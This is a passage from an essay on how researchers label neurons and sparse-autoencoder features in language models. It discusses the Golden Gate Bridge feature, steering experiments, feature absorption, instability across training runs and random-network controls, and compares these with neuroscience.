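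OpenAI's summary of the work reports that most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 units had labels scoring at least 0.8. It also notes that labels describe correlations, so they could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that they do not describe what a unit does for the rest of the model. For example, a unit that responds to full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

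Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and checked whether these fitted the label. On average, the units activated on 64% of the passages that fitted their labels. Only 50% of the passages that activated a unit fitted its label, although this figure depends on the mix of passages tested.

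One unit labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better in the new test (correlation −0.1), though the scores covered only a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. The score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the unit and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the wrong label gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

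In the same paper, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL used the units as their labels suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The experimenter then replaces the activation of a supposed "year" unit with the value it has when the sentence says 2000. If the unit carries the year to the later steps, the model should now answer 2001. The team ran similar swaps in tasks on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. In most of them, the units that GPT-4's labels picked out had no more effect than randomly chosen units. The exception was numbers, but even there, units chosen because their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. The team found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer as expected.

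This result is strong evidence against the labels, but it does not show that GPT-2 XL lacks the information. In the first layer, a fifth of the units could account for 80% of the total effect. The information seems to be spread across hundreds of units, which is one reason to look for directions rather than single units.

### What activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of this kind comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. It responds to pictures of the bridge too, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text.

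To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each passage fitted the label, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label described cleanly. The passages with strong activations all fitted well, but ratings fell as activations weakened. To explain this, they suggest that the model might use weak activations to represent low confidence, that the autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong. They chose this feature because its meaning seemed straightforward, so it is not a typical case.

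*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique by another researcher who trains sparse autoencoders, draws a harsher conclusion from the same ratings. It reads the graph as showing that less than 10% of the feature's activations are on text that is really about the bridge, and that the typical activation is on text Claude 3 Opus rated irrelevant. It compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", since water, too, drowns people only in extreme cases.

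One of the critic's former co-authors replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing them harms the model's predictions more. Both can be right, because the critic counted every activation equally and the co-author weighted them by strength. If 8% of a feature's activations concern the bridge and these are ten times as strong as the rest, they make up 47% of the total activation. The team that studied the curve detectors faced the same issue and also weighted each response by its strength.

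Which count matters depends on how the feature is used. The critic describes a system that shuts down a model when its "code error" feature becomes active. The system would constantly stop the model for no reason if the threshold were too low, and would miss real errors if it were too high.

Sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, was harder to measure. Templeton and colleagues say they could not measure it rigorously because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every example they show. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on the English words, but these sentences are about as clear a reference to the bridge as one could find.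 The critic suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature fails to activate.

Tests on near misses showed that "code error" was a much better label for another feature than "typing error". The feature became active when a Python program contained the misspelled variable "rihgt", which either label could explain. When Templeton and colleagues put the same misspelling into ordinary English, the feature did not activate. It did activate on programs without misspellings that divided by zero or received invalid input. The team did not claim that it covers every code error, and suspected that many features represent different kinds.

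### Steering as a test of a label

These observations don't show that the model uses a feature. Templeton and colleagues tested whether it does by steering, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model writes. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public demonstration in which the altered model's replies kept returning to the bridge.

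Steering corresponds to the experiments in which researchers electrically stimulated face cells and monkeys reported faces more often. It is more precise in one way, because the experimenter can change a single feature instead of a cluster of neighbouring cells. The result shows that the feature's direction can push the model towards talking about the bridge. But an activation of ten times the natural maximum is also an artificial stimulus, applied inside the network, so the result does not show what the feature does at ordinary levels, including its many weak activations on text unrelated to the bridge.

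The tests on code features are more informative because the model's output can be checked against a correct answer. When the team gave the model a correct program and raised the "code error" feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message. When they gave it a faulty program and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model wrote the output that a correct program would have produced. Both results would be expected if the model uses the feature to represent errors. The negative setting is more extreme than switching the feature off, since the autoencoder's feature activations are never below zero. In another example, the model rewrote the code without the fault, but this depended on details of the prompt.

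A feature for addition responded to the name of a function that adds two numbers, and to the name of a function that called another function to do the adding. It did not respond when the function multiplied them. The team asked the model what a function that multiplies 1 by 2 would return, and it normally answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. A general disturbance to the model could have made the answer wrong, but would be unlikely to produce the sum of the two numbers and a matching explanation.

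Templeton and colleagues call such results "compelling evidence" that their labels match how the model uses the features. This seems fair for the addition feature, which was also among the ten features with the largest estimated contribution when the model worked through code that actually involved addition. For the bridge feature, steering is evidence that the model can use the direction, but little evidence that the direction is specific to the bridge. A feature that represented San Francisco tourism in general might also make the model talk about the bridge.

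### When a feature stays silent for no obvious reason

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured sensitivity without having to judge what a passage is about. They studied features for the first letter of a word, which is always known. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, seemed to respond to tokens that start with S. It was active for most of them but not for "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

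The model still had the information. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's activity, and it could detect that "short" starts with S. The model could also name the letter, and removing the "short" feature harmed this ability far more than removing any other feature. But once the team had removed the part of that feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

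This happens because of the loss function. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions, each with a length of 1. The activity for the word "short" is their sum, which has a length of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder could represent it with two active features, which adds 2*λ* to the loss. It could instead point the "short" feature along the sum and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive, which is just as accurate but adds only 1.41*λ*. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of situation, and confirmed it in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the more general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was active.

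Here the "and not" part of Barlow's rule makes the detector less accurate. The rule has become "starts with S and not 'short'", so the exception removes a correct response instead of a near miss. Someone who read only the strongest examples would never notice the exception, because the detector doesn't respond to "short" and the word therefore doesn't appear among them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. Allowing more active features reduced misses but increased false alarms, so no setting solved the problem. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature activates in its place.

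First letters are an unusually simple property, and the experiment does not show how often features for abstract properties have such gaps. But the cause is not specific to first letters. A feature for deception could stay inactive on a particular kind of fraud that has its own feature, so an inactive "deception" feature would not show that a model is being honest.

### Features that differ between training runs

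An autoencoder's features depend partly on the random values its training starts from, whereas a neuron stays the same when a neuroscientist moves the electrode. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these starting values. They matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if both their input weights and their output directions were similar enough. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

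Some of these unshared features had very accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of whether a model could use it to recognise text that activated the feature. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A label can therefore describe a feature accurately even if another run would not have produced that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

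Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. The figure is higher partly because they used a different model and a more lenient test, which compared only the features' directions.

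Removing some of the stable features also did much more damage to the autoencoder's copy and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more unstable features because these are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. Unstable features thus tend to respond to fragments of spelling or punctuation, and stable ones more often to grammar and meaning. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

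Even the unstable features reflect some structure in the model's activity. As a group, they occupy much the same part of that activity in every run, but each run divides that part differently, just as two surveyors could correctly map the same field with axes at different angles. A feature from one run might therefore have no counterpart in another, and a name for such a feature would describe how that run divided the activity more than it would describe the model.

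These results suggest that researchers should train several autoencoders and name the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the most stable features of many runs. After some further training, these reproduced GPT-2's activity almost as well as ordinary ones did. However, stability does not make a label correct. Unit 221 in BERT was stable in the sense that anyone could find it again, but its apparent meaning changed with the text.

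### Random networks and harder tests

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This control would be impossible in an animal. In many settings, the labels of the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models. A plausible explanation is that even a random network responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can still find features that follow particular words. The labels of those features would be accurate, but they would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

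A high average score is therefore not enough by itself. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with random networks and measure how abstract the features are. Features in trained models may still be meaningful. A random network has learned nothing about code that would let a feature make it give the sum instead of the product.

Researchers have also tried to make scoring stricter. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces five ways to score a label, one of which changes the feature's activation and examines the effect. The research group EleutherAI describes another method on its blog, in which a model reads only the label and writes new text that should activate the feature. This tests sensitivity, but the model might write only the most obvious examples. For a feature that responds to "stop" after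 "don't", it could write many sentences with "don't stop" without testing whether "won't stop" also activates the feature.

EleutherAI also warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, which is the same point Barlow made about near misses. Almost any label will distinguish text about the Golden Gate Bridge from a random recipe, but a good test would use text about the Bay Bridge or the Brooklyn Bridge.

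*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that most existing studies with human raters check only whether a label fits the strongest examples. Covering the full range of activations requires many more judgements, and people's ratings are noisy, so the paper explores ways to use fewer judgements and handle the noise.

### Does the experience of neuroscience apply?

The case for the comparison is that both fields make the same inference. Like Lettvin's team, language-model researchers learn what excites a unit most, then choose a name that people will apply to its whole response. This has led to familiar problems. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the name depends on the test set, Huang and colleagues found that units fail to respond to much of what their labels describe, and the critic of the bridge feature worries that such names give "a false sense of security". The calculation for human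 concept cells, in which a small test set makes a cell look exclusive, also applies to a unit judged by ten passages of text.

Templeton and colleagues rely on tests that hardly any neuroscientist could run. They can record every feature at once, repeat an input exactly, write any text they like and change one feature while leaving the others alone. Researchers studying curve detectors could also read the connections between units and rebuild the detectors by hand. If neuroscience's labels failed mainly because animal experiments are difficult, its record is a poor guide to how well labels will work in AI.

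These advantages do not help equally with the three claims in a label.

| What researchers can do with a model | Claim it helps to check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Search millions of passages for the strongest response | The named thing excites the feature most | Another collection may contain something stronger |
| Examine every activation, including weak ones | The feature is specific | Someone must judge whether each passage fits the label |
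| Write near misses, translations and other variants | The feature is specific, and its response survives other changes | Someone must think of the right variants |
| Raise, lower or remove one feature | The model uses the feature as its name suggests | Extreme settings may not resemble normal use |

The first claim benefits most, because researchers can search a whole library for the strongest response. The mistake with unit 221 was also easy to discover, since Bolukbasi's team only needed to run other collections of text through the same model.

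The extra data should matter most for measuring specificity, because most topics are rare. Suppose that one token in a million refers to the Golden Gate Bridge and that the feature responds to all of these. For half its responses to be correct, its false-alarm rate must be no higher than about one in a million. To be 95% confident of this, a researcher would need to see no false alarms in about 3 million unrelated tokens. At one token per second, this would mean recording from a neuron continuously for 35 days. Templeton's team used 10 million tokens just to find out which features were dead.

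A feature's misses are harder to find than its false alarms. A researcher can find false alarms by reading the passages that activated the feature, but finding misses requires identifying the relevant passages among all those that did not. Searching for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" would find many of the passages about the bridge. A computer can find every word that starts with a given letter, which is how Chanin's team discovered absorption. No such search exists for deception, so a researcher would have to rely on people or another model to recognise it, and their mistakes would limit how well anyone could measure the feature's sensitivity.

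AI researchers have their clearest advantage on the third claim because they can change a feature. The addition experiment changed one feature and produced a specific, predictable error, whereas the damage to the toad's pretectum affected several kinds of cell. But Huang and colleagues could also intervene in GPT-2 XL, and they found that most labels failed the test. Running such an experiment makes a wrong label easier to expose, but merely being able to run it doesn't make the label more likely to be right.

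The comparison also leaves out that researchers must first show that a sparse autoencoder's feature is a stable part of the model's activity and not a product of one training run. Neuroscientists mostly avoid this problem, because a frog's convexity detector exists whether or not anyone records from it, and only its name is in dispute. The named features also omit the activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet, so searching their labels cannot show what that activity contains.
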